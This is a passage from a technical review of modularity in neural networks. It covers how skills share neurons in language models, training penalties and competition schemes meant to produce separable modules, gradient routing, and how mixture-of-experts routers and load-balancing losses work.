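| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Some of this is inevitable, since larger sets overlap more by chance. But which row best describes a skill depends on how many neurons the skill uses. If it uses 5%, the last row describes it better than the second.

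Hanna and colleagues looked for parts of a model that can do a task by themselves. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on ten tasks, five on grammar and word forms or meanings and five on reasoning or facts. For each task they found a "circuit", a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers. They then replaced the activity of every connection outside the circuit with its activity on an alternative prompt, and enlarged the circuit until it preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

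These circuits contained about 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections. When Hanna and colleagues selected individual neurons instead, they needed a far larger share of the model, closer to the 25% they needed for whole heads and layers. They counted each number that a component adds to the residual stream as a neuron, so the comparison with Han and colleagues is rough. Still, 0.1% of a model's neurons is probably a small part of what a task requires.

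The larger circuits also showed less separation. The median overlap was 15% between two language tasks and 11% between a language task and a reasoning or factual one, a ratio of about 1.4, the same as in the last row of the table. Every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward layers.

However, Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they tested whether a circuit for one task could perform another. Circuits for language tasks typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on other language tasks, and circuits for reasoning or factual tasks recovered 14% on other reasoning or factual tasks. On tasks of the other kind, the figures were 1% and 5%. Related tasks may therefore share the connections that matter most, even if their circuits as a whole overlap little more than those of unrelated tasks.

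### Does removing the critical neurons remove the skill?

In their main test, Han and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with the one that belongs with the wrong answer, which pushes the rest of the model toward that answer. They also tried two gentler interventions on Qwen2.5-32B, setting the neurons to zero or to their average activation. The table shows the accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain, in points.

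| Domain | Activation from alternative prompt | Average activation | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The losses are still larger within domains than across them, where they are mostly below one point, but even within domains they are small. Switching off the most important neurons for one physical task would leave the model nearly as good at other physical tasks. If those neurons were the whole of a skill, removing them would have reduced performance much more.

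This doesn't rule out removing a skill by disabling a larger set of neurons, such as the combined top neurons of every task in a domain. Han and colleagues set 5% of Qwen2.5-32B's neurons to zero and asked it how heat ages a rubber band. The model got the physics right in broken grammar when it lost its language neurons, and wrote fluently but got the physics wrong when it lost its physical reasoning neurons. This looks like a double dissociation, but it comes from a single question. In a broader test that disturbed the top 5% of neurons for one task at a time, accuracy fell by 43 points within the task's domain and by nearly 17 points in other domains, so the damage at that size is no longer confined to one domain.

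The demonstration also conflicts with AlKhamissi and colleagues' claim that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words. The two groups probably removed different things. Han and colleagues selected neurons that distinguish forms such as "key" and "keys", and a model can lose many of those and still understand a question. Their result therefore doesn't show that reasoning can continue without language processing.

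### Vocabulary, format and answers

Tasks in the same domain often look alike. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two solved examples followed by a new case. Three of the eight language tasks are versions of the same exercise, matching "this" or "these" to a noun. The neurons could be responding to these similarities instead of performing a shared kind of reasoning.

Some of the results are evidence against this. Arithmetic problems in symbols and in spelled-out English rely on many of the same neurons, although the prompts look very different. Arithmetic and computer code also share more neurons than arithmetic and physical reasoning do.

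Han and colleagues also tried to recover the four domains from the prompts alone. They measured similarity between tasks in four ways, from word counts to a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. Clusters based on these measures agreed with the domains much less (0.04 to 0.39) than clusters based on neuron overlap (0.78). Tasks in the same domain still had greater neuron overlap after accounting for similarity between prompts, but the effect was much smaller with the sentence-meaning measure (0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47). Similar meaning may therefore explain a good part of the grouping, though apparently not all of it.

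The other control was GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). It did well on the language tasks but almost never got both prompts right on the reasoning tasks, because it usually preferred the same answer for both. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant. Since GPT-2 received the same prompts, the prompts alone don't seem to produce the full pattern.

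GPT-2 differs from the large models in much more than its ability to reason, though, and the top 0.1% of its neurons is only about 37, so its overlaps are noisy. An early checkpoint of one of the large models, saved before it could do the tasks, would be a better control.

The controls also compare prompts but not answers. Arithmetic tasks all end in numbers, for example, and many social tasks end in emotion words. Because Han and colleagues measured neurons just before the answer, some of the shared neurons may help choose among words of a certain type. *Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026) gives some evidence for this. In its tests with artificial prompts, changing the answer word replaced about 85% of a task's top neurons. The model was small and at the very start of training, so the effect may be weaker in a fully trained one. Testing the same reasoning with different kinds of answer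 would help show whether the shared neurons are tied to the reasoning or to the type of answer.

### When the division forms during training

Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons keep skills from interfering with each other. Predicting the next word of a detective novel can require grammar, logic and an understanding of motives at once, and these computations might disturb each other if they used the same neurons. Learning one skill could also interfere with another, since an adjustment that improves arithmetic might damage grammar. Training doesn't penalize a language model for using more neurons, so saving energy, a common explanation for specialization in brains, can't explain it here.

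Li and Li couldn't tell from their finished models whether interference was the cause, so they trained Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, from scratch and applied attribution patching at every step. They did this twice and followed the longer run for 165 steps, roughly 0.1% of a normal training run for this model. They used 14 tasks and the top 1% of neurons.

They concentrated on two grammar tasks, matching "this" or "these" to regular nouns ("hats") and to irregular ones ("axes"). Before training, when the weights were still random, the two tasks already shared 15% of their top neurons. A third task, which puts an adjective before the noun ("these bad dishes"), shared only about 3% with either. During training, overlap between the first two tasks stayed flat for 17 steps, then rose in two sudden jumps to between 53% and 61%. The other training run also had two jumps, at slightly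 different steps.

Li and Li conclude that avoiding interference can't have caused the division, because the pattern appears before the model has learned anything. But the early pattern probably has a simpler source. In the first two tasks, the last word before the answer changes between prompts ("this" or "these"). In the third, the last word is the adjective, which stays the same. Pythia's first feed-forward layer receives only the current token, so when that token is the adjective, its neurons activate identically on both prompts and their attributions must be zero. Li and Li did find attributions of exactly zero for every neuron in that layer. One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with this explanation, since inserting a random word before the noun didn't have the same effect. If the explanation is right, the initial overlap comes from where the prompts differ and is little evidence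 of how a trained model divides its work.

The later jumps are more informative because they occurred only in the language tasks, the only ones the model was improving on. For physical reasoning, overlap within the domain stayed almost equal to overlap with other domains, apart from a brief rise in one pair of tasks. This fits the idea that learning creates the division and agrees with the GPT-2 comparison, but it doesn't show that interference is the reason.

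Li and Li also tested directly for conflict by checking whether different tasks pulled the shared neurons in the same direction. In one run, agreement fell below that of random neurons as the shared set grew, then recovered after some neurons dropped out. This is roughly the pattern that avoiding interference would produce. In the other run, the dips were much smaller and no large group of neurons dropped out afterward.

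These experiments mostly track two nearly identical tasks coming to share neurons, whereas the interference account is about different skills moving apart. Overlap between domains also seems to have risen over the same steps, from 6% to 18% for grammar and physical reasoning, so any separation between them would have to come later. Zhang and colleagues followed T5 throughout training and found that the ranking of its neuron groups on each problem was largely stable after about 15% of training, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. Averaging over a group smooths out changes in its members, but random groups settled more slowly, so averaging doesn't fully explain the difference.

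## Training ordinary networks to form modules

Ordinary training produces clusters that are only slightly cleaner than chance, and in language models even unrelated skills share some of their most important neurons. Researchers have therefore tried to change the training so that a network without built-in divisions develops clearer ones. Most of their methods keep the usual loss and add a penalty:

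total loss = task loss + λ × penalty.

The constant λ controls the trade-off between task performance and a lower penalty. Some penalties apply to connections between clusters, others to long connections or to all connections. One recent penalty applies to inputs that activate several groups of neurons about equally.

### Penalizing eigenvalues

The n-cut is awkward to use as a training penalty because a penalty has to change smoothly with the weights, and the n-cut jumps whenever the algorithm moves a neuron to another cluster. Filan and colleagues instead penalized the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, because a graph whose k-th smallest eigenvalue is near 0 splits easily into k clusters. In the four-neuron network with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 0.2. Halving the two weak weights lowers it to about 0.105, and removing them lowers it to 0.

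They trained twenty small networks on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, ten with a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues and ten without. Computing eigenvalues for larger networks took too long, mostly because of a coding problem they noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. The table again gives the chance that a random step leaves the cluster it started in.

| Training | Trained | Shuffled | Networks that beat all their shuffles | Test accuracy |
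|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.5% | 83.6% | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, pruned | 59.3% | 61.9% | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Eigenvalue penalty | 74.4% | 67.8% | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Eigenvalue penalty, pruned | 45.9% | 52.6% | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

The figures only partly support Filan and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty makes networks more clusterable, both absolutely and relative to their shuffles, with little loss of accuracy. Without pruning, the penalized networks were less clusterable than their own shuffles, so the penalty may have worked mainly by making the weights more uneven. With pruning, they did better against their shuffles, but their error rate was 10.4%, compared with 6.6% for pruned networks without the penalty.

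A method that takes less compute changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. This keeps the average size of a weight the same, since 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1, but 46% of the total weight starts inside clusters instead of 10%. Fully connected networks ended up more clusterable, especially after pruning, and lost no test accuracy. A milder version increased clusterability much less in convolutional networks.

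Because the tags were random, the clusters they created initially had nothing to do with digits or clothing. A trained network's clusters can therefore come from its starting weights rather than its task.

### The clusterability loss

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, the first version of their study of cross-cluster modularity, used a penalty that is much easier to compute. They minimized

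total loss = cross-entropy − λC,

where cross-entropy is the standard task loss for classifiers and language models, and C is the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters.

The trainer fixes the clusters in advance. With four clusters, for example, the first quarter of the neurons in each layer can form one cluster, the next quarter another, and so on. Before training, the neurons in a layer are interchangeable, so how they are grouped shouldn't matter much. Golechha and colleagues also tried choosing the clusters with a spectral algorithm, but its small initial advantage disappeared during training.

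This penalty is strong compared with the task loss. Random weights in four equal clusters give C ≈ 0.25. With λ = 40, one of the values used, raising C to 1 in a single layer lowers the total loss by 30, whereas a classifier that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of only 2.3. Training will therefore remove most connections between clusters, almost regardless of what those connections do, and the network has to learn its task with the connections that remain.

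Networks trained to form modules do so surprisingly well. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 with every component completely separated into clusters. Its representation of the numbers closely resembled the one other researchers found in ordinary networks, so it probably learned the same algorithm.

Golechha and colleagues took trained language models and trained them further on Wikipedia text. Two passes through the text raised C in Pythia-70m from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters, and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight. In GPT-2 small, they measured how far they could separate each feed-forward matrix before performance suffered. Except in the first layer, the matrices that read from the residual stream separated further than those that write to it. They later extended the tests to Gemma, a family of open models from Google.

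A high C describes only one matrix at a time, though, so an unpenalized matrix in the next layer can still mix the outputs of two separate clusters. These models were also trained and checked on Wikipedia text, so an unchanged loss there doesn't show that they kept all their other abilities.

Separating the clusters also made circuits smaller. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed connections one at a time as long as the network could still recognize the class, and called the remaining connections the class's effective circuit. Circuits in ordinary networks had 61.25% more parameters on average than circuits in clustered ones. Some of this difference probably follows from the penalty itself, because perfect separation into four equal clusters leaves three quarters of a layer's weights at zero. A fairer comparison would be with networks trained with a penalty on the same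 number of randomly chosen connections.

### Switching clusters on and off

Golechha and colleagues tested what the clusters do by keeping or removing them, much as Csordás and colleagues did with masks. A switch-on test leaves only one cluster active to see whether it is sufficient for a task, while a switch-off test removes only that cluster to see whether it is necessary.

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks, and another for deer. A third mainly recognized ships but also helped with airplanes and birds. An earlier paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), also reported "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the ten classes.

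In July 2025 they withdrew the 2024 paper, saying that some of its interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques did not scale well. The revised version of the 2025 study still reports smaller circuits, but no longer concludes that clustering makes a network's parts more specialized. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) summarizes the revised result by saying that the clusters "do not reliably become more task-specialized" than those in ordinary networks.

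The class results had lacked a comparison with an ordinary network, trained without the penalty. Removing one of four arbitrary groups of neurons from any classifier will hurt some classes more than others, and each class will have a group whose removal hurts it most. To show that the penalty caused specialization, the differences between classes have to be larger than in the ordinary network.

The language model results have a different problem. For each word that GPT-2 predicted correctly, Golechha and colleagues switched on one of four clusters at a time and counted how many failed to predict the word alone. A count of 4 means that no cluster could do so, while a count of 1 means that three could. The main text, however, treats the count as the number of clusters the model needs, so a count of 1 appears to show that a single specialized cluster makes the prediction.

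About 30% of predictions in the ordinary model had a count of 4, compared with about 1% in the clustered model, where low counts were common. By the paper's definition, this means the clusters were often interchangeable. Each had enough information for the same prediction, which is closer to duplication than to a division of labor. Many of these predictions may also have depended little on the feed-forward clusters, because the attention layers kept working throughout the test.

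The penalty apparently has little effect on accuracy. When Rossigneux and Haroun applied it to another image classifier, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.7% on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 49.0%, well within the variation between runs.

### Charging for the length of connections

In brains, a different pressure favors keeping neurons that communicate close together, because long nerve fibers use more energy and space than short ones. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) trained tiny networks with an evolutionary algorithm and found that selecting for low connection costs can produce modules.

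Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, adapted this idea to ordinary training, in a method they call brain-inspired modular training. An ordinary network has no geography. If two neurons in a layer trade places and take their connections with them, neither the outputs nor the usual penalties change. Liu and colleagues gave every neuron a position and charged each connection

length × |weight|.

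In some experiments, each layer was 2 units wide and 0.1 units from the next. The penalty per unit of weight was 0.1 for a connection to the neuron directly opposite and 2.1, or 21 times as much, for a connection from one end of a layer to the other end of the next.

Gradual changes to the weights can leave neurons stuck in positions that make their connections longer than necessary. Every 200 steps, the method therefore looks for pairs of neurons in the same layer that could swap positions to shorten the connections.

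The resulting networks are sparse enough that a person can see their structure in a diagram. One network had to compute two formulas,

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³,

which have no inputs in common. It split into two unconnected parts, one for each formula. Another had to compute x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². Here separate parts would have been wasteful, and the network instead computed each square once and shared it among the outputs. The method can therefore reveal a division that the task already has, without forcing one on every task.

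Liu and colleagues describe the performance loss as absent or modest. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, so the network made a third more errors. On two of the three formula tasks, the error became about 8 and 11 times as large but remained small.

The method can also produce parts that look separate but perform one task together. A network that adds numbers modulo 59 developed three parallel branches. Removing one branch lowered accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the branch. Each branch seems to provide only part of the information, so the network needs all three to identify the right answer reliably. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but a majority vote among three voters would usually give the same result with one voter removed.

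These branches are not unique either. Changing the starting weights by about one millionth noticeably changed the finished network's connections, though the branches mostly stayed in the same positions. Auditors could therefore get different maps from almost identical training runs. Liu and colleagues tested only small networks, which took at most two hours to train on a laptop processor, and left open whether the method works for large language models.

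### Why sparsity can discourage duplication

Shi and colleagues used a simpler penalty that applies to all connections regardless of length. In networks that learned five calculations on the same two numbers, the penalty made the later layers more specialized. They found similar effects when the tasks were logical operations or arithmetic on pairs of digit images, and in a small transformer.

A penalty on the absolute values of the weights (L1) produced small, specialized parts. A penalty on their squares (L2) at the same strength setting left much larger parts, which also preserved their calculations less well. The same setting does not necessarily put the same pressure on the weights, but there is good reason to expect a difference. L1 pushes a weight toward zero equally hard however small it gets, so it can eliminate the weight completely, while the push from L2 weakens as the weight shrinks.

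L1 also penalizes duplication. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in a row, each equal to 1. Two half-strength copies of this path could produce the same output, each using two weights of about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. The sum of squares is 2 either way, so the L2 penalty is the same. The sum of absolute values rises from 2 to 2.83, so L1 training favors doing each calculation in one place.

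With a strong L1 penalty, the median specialization score in the last hidden layer rose from 0.52 after 1,000 passes through the training data to 0.88 after 5,000, while the first layer remained much less specialized. Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers compute features used in several calculations, and that the calculations become easier to separate in later layers.

They also tried to favor one calculation by counting its errors five times as heavily. Favoring ab or a(a + b) improved all five calculations. Favoring a² or b² improved that calculation but made the others worse on average, and favoring a + b made all five worse. The number of weights devoted to the other calculations also changed but did not consistently shrink, so giving a skill priority does not reliably place it in its own part of the network.

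### Cutting connections without dividing the work

In the weather network, Left and Right could be completely separate and still each compute half of both the frost and flood scores. C is 1 in that arrangement and also when Left handles frost and Right handles flood, so the clusterability loss doesn't favor either arrangement.

The training examples need not favor dividing the work between the two halves either. Every example passes through both halves, and both learn from every mistake. A sparsity or length penalty is higher when the halves duplicate work, which can be enough to separate them when different outputs need different calculations, as in the two-formula network. Image classes are harder to separate this way because recognizing a truck and recognizing a ship both require detecting edges, corners and textures, and a network uses fewer connections when it shares those features.

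Other methods control which examples each part learns from. If Left learned only from frosty days and Right only from wet ones, they would probably come to differ even with many connections still between them. The examples can be divided through competition between the parts or by labels the trainer supplies.

### Groups that compete for inputs

Rossigneux and Haroun divide a layer into groups of neurons, usually four, that compete to respond to each image. They measure each group's response as the square root of the sum of its squared activations, then set all but the strongest group to zero. Only the strongest group passes information on, so it is the only group that learns from the image's classification error.

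Without a further penalty, one group could win every time. A slightly stronger group would get more images, improve more and win still more often. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore turn the strengths of the groups' responses into probabilities q that add up to 1, and minimize

routing loss = average H(q) − H(average q),

where H(q) = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …) is the entropy. H is 0 when one group has all the probability and highest when the groups are tied. The formula therefore rewards a clear winner for each image and an even share of wins overall.

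With two groups and two images, suppose the probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) for one image and (0.1, 0.9) for the other. The average entropy is 0.33, and the average probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69, so the routing loss is about −0.37. The loss is lowered only when the choices are both clear and different. It is 0 if the same group has a probability of 0.9 for both images, or if both images have probabilities of (0.5, 0.5).

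The routing loss doesn't use the image's class, so it could be just as low if one group processed bright images and another processed dark ones. The groups still came to specialize in recognizable kinds of images, such as dogs or vehicles. Classes from the same broad category shared a group about three times as often as they would by chance.

Rossigneux and Haroun measured specialization as the mutual information between an image's class and its strongest group, meaning how much knowing one reveals about the other. With four groups, this is at most ln 4, about 1.39.

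| Training | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Mutual information | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 | 47.8% | 0.11 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.7% | 0.05 | 49.0% | 0.14 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.65 | 48.9% | 0.49 |

This comparison favors competition somewhat, because only that method trains the groups to respond with different strengths. In an ordinary network, a group could matter a lot for dogs without having the strongest response to them. A removal test is therefore more informative. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that most often had the strongest response to it. They then removed one group at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on the classes assigned to it and on all the others.

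| Training | Layer | Lost on own classes (points) | Lost on other classes (points) | Effective number of groups with classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 3.4 |
| Clusterability loss | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| Competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 |
| Clusterability loss | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 1.7 |
| Competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 4.0 |

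Even in the ordinary network, removing a group hurt its own classes more than others, so tests of specialization need that network as a baseline. In the second layer, the difference between own and other classes was about 11 points both with and without competition. The thirteenfold to eighteenfold gains in mutual information on ImageNet-100 therefore greatly overstate how much more specialized the groups became in this layer, as judged by the damage from removing them. The third layer gives better evidence that competition increases specialization, since the difference there was about 18 points with competition and 7 without it.

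The clusterability loss also looks better here than the revised conclusion of Golechha and colleagues suggests. In both layers, its clusters showed a larger difference than the ordinary network's groups. But it divided the classes very unevenly. In the third layer, the effective number of clusters with classes was only 1.7, so most classes belonged to one or two clusters. No method in the table produced a clean separation, since removing a group always lowered accuracy on classes assigned to other groups by at least 9 points.

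### Learning to work alone

Competition also affects how much the groups depend on one another. Rossigneux and Haroun trained another version with the same routing loss but left all the groups switched on. Each group still came to prefer certain classes. When the researchers then switched off all but the winning group, accuracy fell sharply because the groups had come to rely on one another. A preference for certain inputs is therefore weak evidence that part of a network can work alone.

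The groups that trained one at a time had the opposite problem. In one run, switching on all four groups lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 53.5%. In a network with competition in two layers, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 36.2%. Each group had learned to work without the others, and their combined signals disrupted the next layer.

Competition works better in later layers, where Shi and colleagues also found more specialization. It lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in the first of the three fully connected layers, but did not lower it in the second and third in single runs. Early features are probably useful for too many classes to limit each image to a quarter of them. Dividing a layer more finely also lowers accuracy, which was 56.8% with 16 groups in the second layer, about two points below the ordinary network.

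Networks with more groups partly subdivided the groups found by networks with fewer, even though Rossigneux and Haroun trained them separately. With competition, about 28% of the class pairs that shared a group in the four-group network also shared one in the eight-group network, compared with 14% expected by chance. With the clusterability loss, 22% did, slightly below the 24% expected by chance. Competition therefore seems to find some structure in the images that doesn't depend on a particular training run.

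Rossigneux and Haroun also tried choosing the winning group with a learned router, a small map that scores the groups, as in a mixture-of-experts model. The router did about as well as competition when there were four groups but much worse when there were 16, where its accuracy fell to 51.0%. The network was a small image classifier, so this result is weak evidence about routers in large language models. They applied competition to at most a few layers, including some in a small vision transformer, and did not test language models.

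### Choosing the division by label

Competition lets the network find its own division, which may not be the one an auditor needs. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient routing* (2024), lets the trainer choose. The trainer specifies which data may update which part of the network. For a weight w and a training example x, the update has the form

change in w = −step size × m(w, x) × gradient,

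where m is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. In ordinary training, m is always 1.

If a trainer labels some texts as about breaking into computers and sets m so that these texts update only one group of neurons, that group should learn most of what is specific to them. The trainer can delete the group after training. Golechha and colleagues cite this kind of selective removal as a benefit of the method. Mixture-of-experts models can use a related approach, described in "Training experts to divide the work by subject", that assigns whole documents to pools of experts.

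Gradient routing by itself controls only which weights learn from an example. The whole network can still process every text, so other parts may come to depend on the chosen group, as happened when Rossigneux and Haroun left all their groups switched on. Deleting the group could then damage unrelated skills.

The labels also limit the method. A dangerous text that the trainer failed to label can update the rest of the network, and so can an ordinary programming lesson that teaches part of the same skill. Competition needs no such labels, but it doesn't push everything about breaking into computers into one group unless that happens to lower the loss.

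## How a mixture-of-experts router sends tokens to experts

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) language models select among groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. Rossigneux and Haroun's classifiers did something similar for each image, but they had to run every group before selecting the one with the strongest response. An MoE layer's router selects experts before any of them run, so the model runs only the selected ones.

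### One token and four experts

A token arrives at an MoE layer as a hidden state h, the list of numbers in its residual stream after some rescaling. The router is a matrix W with one row for each of the n experts. Multiplying it by h gives every expert a score,

g = Wh,

and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(gᵢ) / (e^(g₁) + … + e^(gₙ)).

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities, rescales those probabilities so that they add up to 1 again, and uses them as weights. If Eᵢ(h) is what expert i computes from h, the layer's output is

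y = the sum of wᵢEᵢ(h) over the k chosen experts.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the layer keeps two of four experts.

| Expert | Its row of W | Score | Probability | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 64.4% | 0.73 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 23.7% | 0.27 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3.2% | 0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 8.7% | 0 |

If expert 1 computes (1, −1) and expert 2 computes (3, 1), the output is 0.73 × (1, −1) + 0.27 × (3, 1) = (1.54, −0.46), which the layer adds to the residual stream. The model has to store all four experts but runs only two for this token.

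Each MoE layer has its own router and experts, so expert 3 in one layer is unrelated to expert 3 in the next. The router routes each token separately, so two words in the same sentence can go to different experts.

Each expert is either chosen or not, so the choice provides no gradient for training, but the weights 0.73 and 0.27 do. If giving expert 1 more weight would have lowered the loss, training adjusts W to raise expert 1's score relative to expert 2's. Experts 3 and 4 are not updated on this token, and the router gets no information about whether they would have done better.

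### Experts that competed for cases

The idea is much older than language models. In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, wanted to stop subtasks from interfering with each other when one network learns them all. Their system had several small expert networks and a gating network, which did the job of today's router. Earlier systems of this kind had compared the correct answer with a blend of the experts' outputs:

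error = (target − (p₁o₁ + p₂o₂ + …))²,

where oᵢ is expert i's output and pᵢ its share. Suppose the target is 10 and two experts with equal shares answer 8 and 14. The blend is 11, which is too high, so training pushes both answers down. The first expert moves further from the correct answer in order to compensate for the second. Jacobs and colleagues objected that experts trained this way learn to cooperate, and that many of them end up working on every case.

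They made the experts compete by charging each one for its own mistake:

error = p₁(target − o₁)² + p₂(target − o₂)² + ….

In the example this is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 10, and training now pushes both answers towards 10. It also raises the share of any expert whose error is below the average, which here is the first expert, with an error of 4. The experiments used a variant that also makes the better expert learn faster. With these numbers, the variant would give the first expert more than 99% of the weight in the adjustment.

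They tested the system on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, with each recording reduced to two frequencies. The vowels form two pairs that are easy to confuse, and each expert could draw only one straight line between classes. Different experts learned to separate different pairs. The system matched an ordinary network's 90% accuracy on new speakers after about half as many passes through the data. In every run, though, only two or three of the four or eight experts ended up being used.

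Nowlan and Hinton (1991) ran a larger test with ten vowels in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* and found that the division of labor depended strongly on the gating network's input. When the input was only the two frequencies, the network grouped vowels by tongue position, and one expert always handled all four front vowels. When the input was the speaker's identity instead, it grouped the speakers roughly into men, women and children. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children, while the women were more spread out. Both divisions make sense to people, but the data allowed more than one.

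### Cheap capacity

In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) used experts for a different purpose, to add parameters without a matching increase in computation. A network with more parameters can learn more from its training data, but in an ordinary network every parameter adds to the computation for every word. They put a layer of up to 131,072 experts inside a language model and ran only a few per word. The 1991 system ran every expert on every case, so its experts saved no computation.

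One of their models had 4.3 billion parameters, not counting those that handle the vocabulary, while the best earlier model on the same benchmark had 151 million. The larger model made slightly better predictions with 6% of the computation. On a larger collection of news text, a model with 65,536 experts had 39% lower perplexity than an ordinary model with the same computation per word. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.) Perplexity rose again with 131,072 experts, possibly because each expert was used too rarely.

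The layer blends the outputs of the chosen experts, and the loss depends only on the final result, so experts chosen together can still learn to make up for each other's mistakes, which Jacobs and colleagues were trying to avoid. Competition determines which experts are chosen. The loss does not require any expert to handle a subject that people would recognize. Specialization was the purpose of the 1991 system, but here it is at most a side effect of making predictions with little compute.

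### Fine-grained and shared experts

Some later MoE language models used only a few large experts. Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released in 2023, has eight per layer and uses two for each token. The drawback, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), is that large experts tend to learn the same common skills as each other, and the router can combine knowledge only in coarse blocks.

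Newer models split the experts into smaller ones and use more of them at once. A layer that picks 2 of 8 experts has 28 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four, the layer can pick 8 of 32 for the same amount of computation, which gives about 10.5 million combinations. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 experts for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2, and attributes better performance to this wider choice of combinations.

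Many recent models also have shared experts, which process every token without going through the router. The output then becomes

y = the sum of all shared experts' outputs + the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs.

*Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that the shared experts are meant to learn what most tokens need so that the routed experts can specialize. The architecture allows this division but does not enforce it.

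The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). The expert counts in the table come from *GC-MoE K3* (2026) for Kimi K3 and from the developers' report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts | Possible choices per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
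| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 | about 4 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 | about 7 × 10³³ |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, or 3%, for each token. Each routed expert nearly always runs alongside five other routed experts and a shared one, so an auditor studying what one expert does would have to consider the others too.

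### Load balancing

The unused experts in the vowel experiments were an early sign that a few experts can take over. Rossigneux and Haroun's competing groups could also do this when there was no penalty. Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts, four of them active per word, and did nothing to prevent a takeover. The busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, or more than a quarter of all words. The model's perplexity was 39.8, compared with about 35.6 when they added a penalty for uneven use.

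Imbalance also wastes hardware. Large models keep their experts on different processors, and a layer can't finish until the busiest expert has.

The usual remedy is to add a load-balancing loss to the training objective, multiplied by a small constant. For n experts, the loss is

n(f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ),

where fᵢ is the share of the router's choices that went to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave that expert. The formula needs both because fᵢ is a count and has no slope, while Pᵢ changes smoothly with the router's weights. Training lowers the loss by reducing the probabilities of the experts with the highest counts.

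With four experts used equally, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is ¼, and the loss is 4 × 4 × ¼ × ¼ = 1. If one expert receives all the tokens and all the router probability, its f and P are both 1, and the loss is 4. If the experts receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the tokens, and the average probabilities match, the loss is 1.2.

### Balancing one batch at a time

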